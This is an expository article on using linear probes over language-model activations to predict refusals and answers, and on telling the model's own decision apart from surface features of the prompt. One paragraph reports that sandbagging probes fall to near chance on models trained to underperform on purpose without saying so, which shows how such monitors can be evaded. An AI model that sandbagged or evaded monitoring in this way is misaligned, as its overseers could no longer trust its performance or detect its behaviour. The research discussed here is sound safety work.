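# Telling a Model's Own Decision from Features of Its Prompt When Predicting Behavior from Activations

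## What might a probe be reading when it predicts a model's answer?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. While it processes a text, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on some of these numbers to predict a property of the text or of the model's reply. Probes take little compute to train and run, and researchers have used them to predict a model's answer before it has written any of it, such as whether it will refuse a request or which option it will choose in a multiple-choice question.

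Probes often predict a model's answer accurately, but accuracy alone does not show what a probe relies on. It may be reading an answer already present in the model's activations, or it may have learned to guess the answer from the wording of the question. A company that wants to intercept harmful requests can use either kind of probe, as long as new requests resemble those the probe was trained on. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the model's answer is fixed in advance, or who needs the probe to work on requests that people have reworded to get past it.

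### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For every token, the model carries a vector (an ordered list of numbers) up through the stack. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the vector. The activation at a given layer and token is the running total at that point. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields about 13 million numbers across all layers. The model turns the last token's activation at the final layer into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

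Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the prompt is the first place where an activation can reflect the whole prompt. It is also the last place before the model produces any output, and researchers call it the pre-generation position. In chat models, this token usually comes after the user's text, because the software adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) try each of these formatting tokens at every layer and keep the combination of token and layer that gives the best predictions.

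The prompt and the model's weights fully determine the activation at the pre-generation position. They also determine the answer if the model always picks its most likely next token. The prompt and the model's decision are therefore not separate sources of information. Researchers use "decision" here to mean only the answer the model will give, or its distribution over answers when it samples tokens according to their probabilities. They want to distinguish results that require the model's own computation from surface features, such as length, topic or wording, that a much simpler method could detect without the model.

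### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for refusals, a researcher runs the model on hundreds or thousands of requests, storing the activation at the pre-generation position in one layer and recording whether the model then refused. The activations are the probe's inputs, and the recorded outcomes are its labels. The model stays frozen throughout.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation *x* by its own weight, adds up the products and then adds an offset *b*, which gives the score *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*. Logistic regression, the standard training method, converts *s* into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) and adjusts *w* and *b* to fit these probabilities to the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies everything on one side as a refusal.

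A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,000 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on those prompts is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers test it on held-out prompts. They also need a third set of prompts for choosing the layer and token position, because the best test score across 32 layers and several positions is partly luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of their training prompts for these choices and run the chosen probe on the test prompts only once.

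Even a held-out prompt can resemble the training prompts too closely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos holds out one type of prompt at a time, together with its unsafe counterpart, so that the probe is tested on words it was not trained on. A random split would put the same alarming words in both the training and test sets.

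Researchers mostly report a probe's performance as accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts on which the probe is right. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when one outcome is much more common, because a predictor that always names that outcome already does well. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, whatever the mix of cases. One of the probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predicts whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, will solve a problem. Its AUROC averages 0.84 over three sets of problems, of which the model solves about 72%. A predictor that always predicts "solved" would have an accuracy of about 72% on these problems and an AUROC of 0.5.

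### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 held-out requests, of which the model refuses 400 and answers 600. The probe correctly predicts 360 of the refusals and 540 of the answers, for a total of 900 correct predictions. Always predicting "answers" would be right 600 times, so the probe seems to be detecting something substantial.

The researcher then tries a simple rule, predicting a refusal whenever the request contains the word "weapon". In this set, 340 of the refused requests and 60 of the answered ones contain the word. Some of those 60 are questions about museum collections.

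| Predictor | Refusals caught (of 400) | Answered requests passed (of 600) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "answers" | 0 | 600 | 60% |
| The word "weapon" | 340 | 540 | 88% |
| Probe | 360 | 540 | 90% |

The probe's lead has shrunk from 30 points to two, but that does not prove that the probe detects the word, because the same totals can come from very different sets of errors. The rule is wrong on 120 requests and the probe on 100. If the probe's 100 errors all fall among the rule's 120, the two disagree on just 20 requests. The probe then also gets the museum questions wrong, and for practical purposes it is a slightly improved word detector. If instead the two never err on the same request, the probe is right on all 120 requests where the word misleads, so it must be using something else, even though its accuracy is still only 90%. To tell which is the case, the researcher has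 to look at requests where the word does not match the model's behavior, and a typical dataset holds few of those.

XSTest deliberately includes benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos trained probes on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and their AUROC on XSTest was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful as unsafe. The probes were therefore reading something besides the words, but they were also reading whether a prompt sounded harmful.

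### Four readings of a successful probe

The most ordinary explanation of a probe's high score is that it reads a surface feature of the prompt, like the word "weapon". It can also combine many weak cues from topic, length and phrasing, all of which leave traces in the activations. Prompt-only baselines predict the model's answer from the text without its activations, which measures how well such cues predict the answer. Matched inputs keep chosen features equal so that the probe cannot use them.

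The probe may also be reading the correct answer, which is often the same as the model's answer. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 two-option questions right, someone with a perfect answer key and no access to the model would correctly predict its choice 900 times. In the refusal case, the "correct answer" is whether a request ought to be refused. The labels in XSTest record this, so Tsatsos's probes are trained on what a model should do, and their scores do not show what any of the models will do. To distinguish the correct answer from the model's answer, researchers look at questions the model gets wrong, or compare models that answer the same question differently.

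A probe may also be using patterns it memorized in training. With thousands of weights, it can store associations that the model's activations do not single out, such as that prompts from a certain template tend to end in refusal. If the same template appears among the test prompts, the association helps the probe predict those answers too. In this case, the probe itself may have learned the link between prompt and answer, with the activations providing only a detailed description of the input. Control tasks, in which the labels are random but consistent, show how much a probe can learn by memorizing alone.

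Most researchers hope the probe is reading the model's own upcoming answer, but no test detects this directly. The case for it gets stronger as the other explanations are ruled out, and measures of added information quantify how much the activations add for a predictor that already has the prompt. The four explanations can also hold at once, since a single weight vector can draw on all of them, and the overall score does not show how much each contributes.

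### A published case

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) shows that activations can predict a model's upcoming behavior. Ashok and May gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from eight public datasets, cut down to two options each, and had it write an explanation before its answer. One question was whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. The prompt ended with "Explanation:", and they trained a linear probe on the activation at that colon, from layer 18 of 32, to predict which option the model would name after writing its explanation.

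The probes beat chance on all eight datasets, but by widely varying amounts. On ARC, which consists of grade-school science questions, the probe correctly predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time. The probes did poorly on three others, which cover medical entrance exams, physical common sense and a broad range of academic subjects. Ashok and May therefore let each probe abstain. They used a separate set of prompts to find the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right. Below that level, they ignored the probe and let the model continue writing. Across 27 datasets, which also cover sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact checking, this cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average and never lowered its accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

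*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* applies the same method to refusals. When the model was told to reason first and then decline unanswerable questions or malicious requests, the probes were confident on 15% to 83% of the prompts, depending on the dataset, and right more than 90% of the time when confident. According to the abstract of the paper's later conference version, a warning system that uses such probes reduces successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse) by 91%.

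The calibration step comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't show how much of what the probe reads is the model's decision. The guarantee limits the error rate on prompts like those in the calibration set, and one could calibrate the "weapon" rule the same way and get the same guarantee. Ashok and May also found that a probe on the earliest tokens of a question did no better than chance, and that its performance jumped towards the final tokens. But the options come near the end of the prompt, so someone reading only the text could not have chosen between them any earlier either.

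The first version of the paper, from February 2025, has no classifier that sees only the prompt text. It compares the probes with chance, with probes at other layers and token positions, and with probes on models of other sizes. Its closest check on the text is a near-zero correlation between input length and how often the probe is right, which doesn't show whether length or wording predicts the model's answer. The lack of a text-only classifier matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will mostly go by what the reviews say, so a simple word count would probably predict its verdicts well too. It is harder to see how counting words would help with the multiple-choice question about osteoclasts, so the multiple-choice results are more interesting. The probes also vary most on those tasks.

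On average, the model became about half a point more accurate when the probe's confident predictions replaced its own answers. The model is more likely to be wrong when the probe mispredicts its answer, and Ashok and May attribute the gain to this correlation. With two options, if the model's answer is wrong and the probe mispredicts it, the probe has predicted the correct answer. Some of the probes may therefore be tracking the correct answer, or the model's first inclination before its explanation leads it to a wrong answer. But very hard questions, on which both the probe and the model are close to guessing, would produce the same correlation.

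Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be *incorrect*, and these stayed near chance. They suggest that a linear probe cannot detect what the model itself has no means of identifying. Lugoloobi and colleagues did predict success and failure, with the AUROC of 0.84 mentioned above, but their model had to solve mathematics problems rather than choose between two options. Such problems differ in difficulty, and some of that difficulty shows in the text, so they ran two text-only predictors on the same problems. One used counts of individual words and reached an AUROC of 0.64. The other used only the number of words in the question and reached 0.61.

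## What can activations tell us that the prompt does not?

The probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained predicted a model's success much better than word counts did. For any one model, though, the activations cannot contain information about the outcome that the text of the problem lacks, because the model computes them from that text and its own fixed weights, and computation alone cannot add information. It can only make information easier to extract, and most claims about what a probe reads are really claims about how easily the information can be extracted.

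### Why the prompt already contains everything

Let *P* be the prompt, *A* the activation at the pre-generation position, and *Y* the model's answer. Since the weights are fixed, *A* = *f*(*P*) for some function *f*. If a predictor *h* guesses *Y* from *A*, anyone with the prompt and a copy of the model can make the same guesses by computing *h*(*f*(*P*)). The best predictor given the prompt is therefore at least as good as the best predictor given the activation.

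Information theory expresses this with entropy, written *H*(*Y*), which measures uncertainty about *Y* in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally common, and 0.97 bits for a model that refuses 400 of 1,000 requests. *H*(*Y* | *P*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the prompt, and the mutual information is the difference, *I*(*Y*; *P*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *P*). The data-processing inequality then states that, for every function *f*,

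*I*(*Y*; *f*(*P*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *P*).

If the model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the answer, so *H*(*Y* | *P*) is zero and the prompt holds all 0.97 bits. The activation can hold no more than that. This assumes the dataset covers only one model. If it pools the answers of several models, the prompt no longer determines the answer, and an activation may reveal which model is answering.

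In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this inequality to criticize probes that predict grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. They also argued that the two sides are equal. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. In that case, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

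Their assumption that no two sentences share the same activations has since gained strong support. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions come from deliberate choices such as quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same activations. They wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from one layer's activations by trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded vector. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last token's activation is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient way to reconstruct the prompt from it alone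 to future work. A single vector can thus contain the whole prompt in a form that is very hard to read.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the same gap between the information an activation contains and what a probe can extract. BERT's activation for a word determines which word it is, so in theory it holds at least as much information about the part of speech as the word alone does. In eleven languages, they trained neural-network probes on BERT's activations and on fastText vectors, which represent a word without its context. The BERT probes did better in only five, and in Turkish they did 0.13 bits worse. Such losses are impossible in theory, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from limited data. They concede that a network may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of "easier".

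### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They begin by choosing a set *V* of permitted predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor *f* in *V* takes an input *x* and assigns a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible label *y*. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the set is

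*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* achieves.

*H*_V(*Y*) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the input brings:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*).

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best prediction without any input is 50% for each, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per case. If the best logistic regression on the activations gives the actual answer a probability of 90% every time, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits of usable information for logistic regression.

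When *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. When *V* is smaller, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the original text, but an ordinary text classifier can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts it. A network's layers may similarly turn information in the prompt into a form that a linear probe can use.

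In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues, who had concluded that probing may not be well grounded. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a code that gives every sentence its own integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, yet the activations are clearly more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Their method, conditional probing, measures the usable information that activations add for a predictor that already has a baseline.

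With this reply, every result depends on the choice of *V*. A larger set of predictors can reduce the remaining uncertainty but never increase it, and a set rich enough to carry out the network's own computation extracts as much from the prompt as from the activations. Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct set and say that the reasons for choosing one have to come from outside the theory. One such reason supports linear probes. The network's later layers start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, so a linear probe can read roughly what the next layer can pick up in one step. No choice is as natural for predictors that start from the text. A linear classifier on word counts is common, and a second language model that reads the whole prompt would be far stronger.

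### A decision that depends on two cues

Suppose a model checks whether messages to a shop make a clear claim. It answers "yes" when a message contains exactly one of the words "refund" and "replacement". A customer who uses neither word is not making a claim, and one who uses both has not yet decided what to ask for. Suppose also that messages with neither word, only "refund", only "replacement", and both words are equally common.

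| "refund" | "replacement" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no |
| present | absent | yes |
| absent | present | yes |
| present | present | no |

Each word occurs equally often in "yes" messages and "no" messages, so neither is useful on its own. A linear predictor that uses only which words are present cannot do better by combining them. If "refund" has weight *w*₁ and "replacement" has weight *w*₂, the message with only "refund" outscores the one with neither word when *w*₁ is positive, and the one with both when *w*₂ is negative. The message with only "replacement" outscores the one with neither when *w*₂ is positive, and the one with both when *w*₁ is negative. Whatever the signs, exactly two of these four comparisons are correct (a weight of zero produces ties, which count half). The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any weights, and logistic regression can do no better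 than to give every message a probability of 50%.

A layer of the network can use two neurons to combine the cues. Let *n* be how many of the two words the message contains. One neuron outputs *n*, and the other outputs *n* − 1, or zero if *n* is zero. The first output minus twice the second is 1 when the message contains exactly one of the words and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on this layer predicts the model's answer perfectly.

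| Predictor | Best accuracy | AUROC | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the two words | 75% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Linear, on the layer that combined them | 100% | 1 | 1 bit |
| Unrestricted, on the prompt | 100% | 1 | 1 bit |

The 75% in the table comes from the rule "yes if at least one of the words is present", which is wrong only about messages with both. Accuracy therefore makes the linear predictor look better than it is. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, saw the same effect with a noisy version of this problem, which is usually called XOR, for "exclusive or". Their logistic regression classified 71% of the test cases correctly, but the average penalty on its probabilities was 0.696, slightly worse than the 0.693 for answering 50% every time. A neural network with four hidden units got every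 test case right.

A probe that beats a word-counting classifier may thus be reading something the network has computed, but that may still be a simple rule about the wording. In this example, a text classifier that also counted pairs of words would match the probe. The network also may not need such a combination, even if it is present in the activations. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, discusses evidence that language models make "exactly one of two" combinations linearly readable even for features that have little to do with each other. These combinations may arise by accident, as a side effect of other useful computation.

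*Compressed Computation* (2025) addresses a related worry, that a probe may learn the wrong one of two readable signals. Suppose none of the training messages contains the word "replacement". In those messages, the model answers "yes" exactly when "refund" is present, so a probe trained on its answers can learn either the word or the decision. The two give opposite predictions on messages containing both words. In the small artificial network that *Compressed Computation* analyzes, reading the combination of features takes much larger weights than reading the single feature, so the usual penalty on large weights would favor the single feature. If real models behave the same way, standard training will tend to produce a word detector even where the decision is just as readable.

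### What "the model's own computation" can mean

In the loosest sense, activations tell us more than the prompt if the model's behavior is easier to predict from them. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe outperformed word counts, which supports this claim for linear predictors, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap. Comparing activations with the prompt alone is fair only before the model generates text, because later activations also depend on that text. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a TF-IDF classifier, a linear classifier on word counts that gives less weight to words found in most texts. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterward. If the model samples its tokens, its reasoning reflects random choices that can't be predicted from the prompt, so a fair text classifier would need to see the reasoning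 too. The same applies once the model has written its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the activations.

Some researchers make the narrower claim that the signal is specific to the model that gives the answer. Many models have difficulty with the same prompts, and a probe on any of them could detect that. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.83 to 0.87 for a probe on the 70-billion-parameter model whose responses it predicts, and 0.72 for the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that did not produce them.

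Another test is whether the probe's output changes when, and only when, the decision changes. If adding "replacement" to a customer's message that contains "refund" flips the model's answer from "yes" to "no", a probe that tracks the decision must flip too, while a detector for "refund" will not. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains in general terms why such pairs are useful. A predictor with identical inputs in two cases must make the same prediction in both, so if the right predictions differ, it is wrong at least once. Such a pair therefore rules out any explanation that relies only on features that stay the same, but not explanations that rely on features that changed, such as the added word.

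The most demanding meaning is that the model uses the signal to reach its answer. Sion distinguishes information about a future outcome from the operations that construct that information and from its causal effect on the choice, and requires separate evidence for each. Marks's accidental combinations would pass every test of whether a signal can be read from the activations, yet have no causal effect. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to intervene on the activations, for example by adding a vector to them (steering) and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

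A probe can meet the strictest of these requirements and fail the loosest. Suppose a model refuses every request containing the word "weapon" and answers all the others. A probe that detects the word is reading what drives the model's behavior, and its output changes exactly when the decision does. But a text classifier that checks for the word predicts the refusals just as well, and a probe on almost any other model could detect the word too. So if a probe predicts no better than a text classifier, that is only weak evidence that the probe misses the decision, because the decision may simply depend on something easy to read from the prompt.

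### Where the score is settled in advance

At the final layer, a linear probe can always predict the model's choice between two next tokens. The model scores each possible next token using only its final activation *x*, by taking the dot product of *x* (after a rescaling step) with a vector *u* that belongs to that token. It then converts the scores to probabilities. The model therefore prefers "yes" to "no" exactly when (*u*_yes − *u*_no) · *x* is positive, and this expression is a linear probe whose weights are already part of the model. Sion uses this fact to check recordings from Gemma-4-31B, an openly available Google model. The scores recomputed from the stored final activations differed from the model's own by no more than about 0.2, and the choice between the two answers stayed the same.

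An accuracy of 100% at this point shows only that the researcher recorded the activations correctly. The guarantee is weaker at earlier layers, because later layers can still change the running total, and it tells us little about an answer that comes many tokens later. Ashok and May's probes read a middle layer while the model still had an explanation to write, so their results do not follow from how the final layer works. Predicting a refusal is much closer to the guaranteed case when the refusal nearly always opens with the same few words.

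In a model's last layers, the natural comparison for a probe is the model's own margin, the difference between its scores for the two answers. No probe can beat the margin at predicting which answer the model is about to choose, but a probe can beat it at predicting something else, such as which answer is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gave a model an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, which was either right or wrong. At predicting whether the position was right, the margin scored 0.59 and a probe 0.70 on short paths, where chance is 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, they scored 0.54 and 0.58. The probe's lead on short paths is evidence that the model had partly worked out the truth without expressing it.

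Sampling also sets an upper limit on a probe's accuracy. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain prompt in 70% of samples. The activation before sampling is the same each time, so a probe on it makes the same prediction each time and can be right in at most 70% of cases, by predicting "yes". Randomly guessing "yes" 70% of the time would be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Over a whole dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the share of samples that give each prompt's most common answer, averaged over prompts. If that share is 70% for half the prompts and 100% for the other half, the limit is 85%, even for someone who knows every weight in the model.

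Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, states the limit in a general form. Whatever the probe, its *R*² (the share of the variance in the label that it explains) cannot exceed a ceiling set by the full input:

ceiling = 1 − (average variance of *Y* for a given prompt) / (total variance of *Y*).

Suppose half the prompts get "yes" in 70% of samples and the rest in 30%, and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The variance for a given prompt is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the total variance is 0.25, so the ceiling on *R*² is 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. A probe with an *R*² of 0.15 captures nearly all the variance that can be predicted before the model samples its answer, even though the score looks low. Garg therefore judges probes by how much of the headroom they recover, where headroom is the gap between this ceiling and the score that simple inputs achieve.

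Researchers can avoid the sampling limit by running the model many times on each prompt and training the probe to predict the share of "yes" answers. Unlike a single sampled answer, the true share is fixed by the prompt and the weights. Estimating it takes many runs, because even 100 samples of a 70% answer leave a standard error of almost five percentage points. The limit also rises once the model starts to write, because each sampled token can help determine the answer. If the model's reasoning always leads to a definite answer, a probe at the end of the reasoning could approach 100% accuracy on a prompt where it was capped at 70% before the reasoning began. Part of any rise in accuracy during reasoning therefore comes from the probe detecting random choices the model has made since the prompt ended.

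## Could a classifier that sees only the prompt do as well?

A researcher can train a second predictor on the text of the same prompts, with the same labels, and compare its score with the probe's. If the text predictor does as well, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations hold anything a reader of the prompt would miss. The result depends heavily on the choice of text predictor, which can be anything from a rule that always gives the most common answer to a second trained language model.

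### A ladder of baselines

Prompt-only baselines can be arranged roughly by how much they can extract from a text.

| Baseline | What it uses | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The labels alone | One outcome is more common |
| Length and punctuation | A few counts per prompt | Long prompts, numbers, dates, unusual formatting |
| Topic labels | A category for each prompt | The model does worse on some subjects |
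| TF-IDF | Word counts | Telltale words and short phrases |
| Sentence embeddings | A vector from a separate text model | General meaning, including paraphrases |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | The whole text, with a text model's weights adjusted to the task | Word order and combinations of cues |
| Another language model | The whole text and the model's own knowledge | Difficulty, facts and sometimes the correct answer |

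*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes each question with eight numbers, including its length, its number of capitalized words and the year it mentions. These numbers alone are enough to tell with 95% accuracy whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. Topic labels also help, because a model's accuracy varies by topic. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 34% of Kazei's history questions correctly but only 15% of those about cinema.

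A TF-IDF classifier picks up words associated with an outcome, as the rule about "weapon" did in the invented example. Researchers can also test whether a probe relies on such words by deleting them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious prompts fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. That is far below chance, so the edited prompts still differed systematically, but in the opposite direction. The probes depended on the words, though the labels describe the prompt's intent, not a decision by the model.

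With sentence embeddings, a separate text model turns each prompt into a vector, giving texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and a linear classifier predicts the outcome from the vector. Researchers also use these vectors to estimate how much of a signal any reader could get from the question. Fine-tuning also adjusts the text model itself. A fine-tuned encoder could learn the shop's rule from the previous section, "exactly one of *refund* and *replacement*", which a linear classifier on single words cannot. Another language model can also use its own knowledge to recognize that a question about a minor film is hard, or solve a mathematics problem and infer that the first model will probably solve it too.

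A more complex baseline does not always score better. On 153 obscure questions, a classifier using Kazei's eight numbers predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly with 83.0% accuracy, against 75.2% for one using TF-IDF, which must learn far more weights from the same few examples. Researchers therefore run several baselines and compare the probe with the strongest.

### Reading the prompt or reading the response

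*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with a text baseline both before the model writes, when the baseline reads only the prompt, and afterwards, when it also reads the response. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, reasoned step by step through problems from three mathematics datasets. Each of the six model-dataset combinations had 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model solved, so chance was 50%. The probe, a small neural network, predicted from the activations whether the model would succeed. The text baseline used BERT with the same type of network. The description suggests that BERT stayed frozen, which would make this a sentence-embedding baseline and not a fine-tuned encoder.

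| Model and dataset | BERT, prompt | Probe, prompt | BERT, with full response | Probe, with full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA (algebra) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
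| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

Before the model wrote anything, the probe beat BERT, a fairly old text model that read only the problem, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. BERT could therefore predict most of what the probe could. On Llama's Olympiad problems, for example, BERT scored 19 points above chance and the probe 26.

The later columns show how misleading a weak baseline can be. BERT did worse on all three Llama datasets when it could also read the complete solution, although extra text cannot remove information. On the algebra problems, it dropped to chance even though it could read the solution, including any mistakes. A reader who could check the algebra would have been right nearly every time, so the probe's 19-point lead there mostly reflects how little BERT gets from a worked solution. BERT did improve on Mistral's algebra problems. Afzal and colleagues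 suggest this is because Mistral often wrote that the question must contain a mistake when its answer matched none of the options, and a text classifier can easily learn such phrases.

A classifier that sees only the prompt cannot distinguish between outputs that all come from the same prompt. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the instruction "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A probe at the pre-generation position could not distinguish between a model's stories either, because they differ only through random sampling during generation. The text baselines therefore had to read the story so far.

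Jung and colleagues used a language model to mark 23,355 events and label each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of an event, a linear probe predicted the type of later events. The two text baselines used embeddings of the story up to the same point. One embedded that text all at once, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts.

The probes were scored on average precision, which rewards ranking the true cases first. A constant prediction scores about the share of true cases. For the next event, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75, which was 0.04 to 0.09 above the better of the two text baselines. They still beat the constant prediction at least four events ahead, but from the second event on, they did not significantly beat both text baselines. A probe may therefore predict a distant event simply because the story so far makes it likely.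 The size of the probes' lead on the next event is also somewhat uncertain, because an embedding of only the most recent text outperformed both main baselines on three of the four models, though it still scored below the probe.

Text that reveals the answer can be in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviors such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sometimes a system prompt called for the behavior, and sometimes the model described it in its reasoning. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the probes' AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. A prompt-only baseline would expose the probes' reliance on the system prompt but not on the reasoning.

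### ConfabQA

Kazei's study makes an unusually systematic comparison between activations and the prompt as ways to predict whether a small model is about to refuse a factual question or *confabulate*, meaning to give a wrong answer confidently. Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 concern events after the training data ends. Without the obscure questions, the old questions would all be easy and the new ones impossible, so a probe could predict correctness from the date alone. One obscure question asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

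Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It refused only questions about events after its training data ends. For each target, Kazei trained a linear probe on the pre-generation position at each of 29 layers (the model's 28 plus its input) and reported the layer with the best cross-validated accuracy. To cross-validate, Kazei divided the questions into five equal parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other four.

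The probe had to beat the strongest of four prompt baselines: TF-IDF, the eight numbers, the eight numbers plus the subject, and all of these plus the question's category (well-known, obscure or too recent). The last baseline uses more information than a reader of the prompt would have, because it includes the question writer's judgment of how hard the question is. Kazei calls the difference between the probe and the strongest baseline the margin.

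| Prediction for Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Majority | TF-IDF | Eight numbers | + subject | + category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or answers wrongly | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| The same, recent events only | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Answers correctly | 784 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
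| The same, older facts only | 296 | 52.7% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| The same, obscure facts only | 153 | 66.7% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

On older facts, the probe for correct answers is 32 points more accurate than guessing the majority class, but only 3 points more accurate than the strongest baseline. That is about as much as accuracy varies from one part of the data to another. On obscure facts, the baseline that uses the eight numbers is more accurate than the probe. These probes therefore predict correctness mostly by detecting how hard the question is, which a classifier can also judge from the prompt.

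The refusal probe was 7.4 points more accurate than the TF-IDF classifier, which sees only the prompt. That is about 41 more correct predictions on the 549 questions. The margin grew when Kazei removed the older questions, so the date of the event does not explain it. The margin was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, or about a dozen questions, which is within the variation between parts of the data. But Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, and TF-IDF was already right on 93.6% of Llama's refusals and wrong answers, so the probe had little room to improve.

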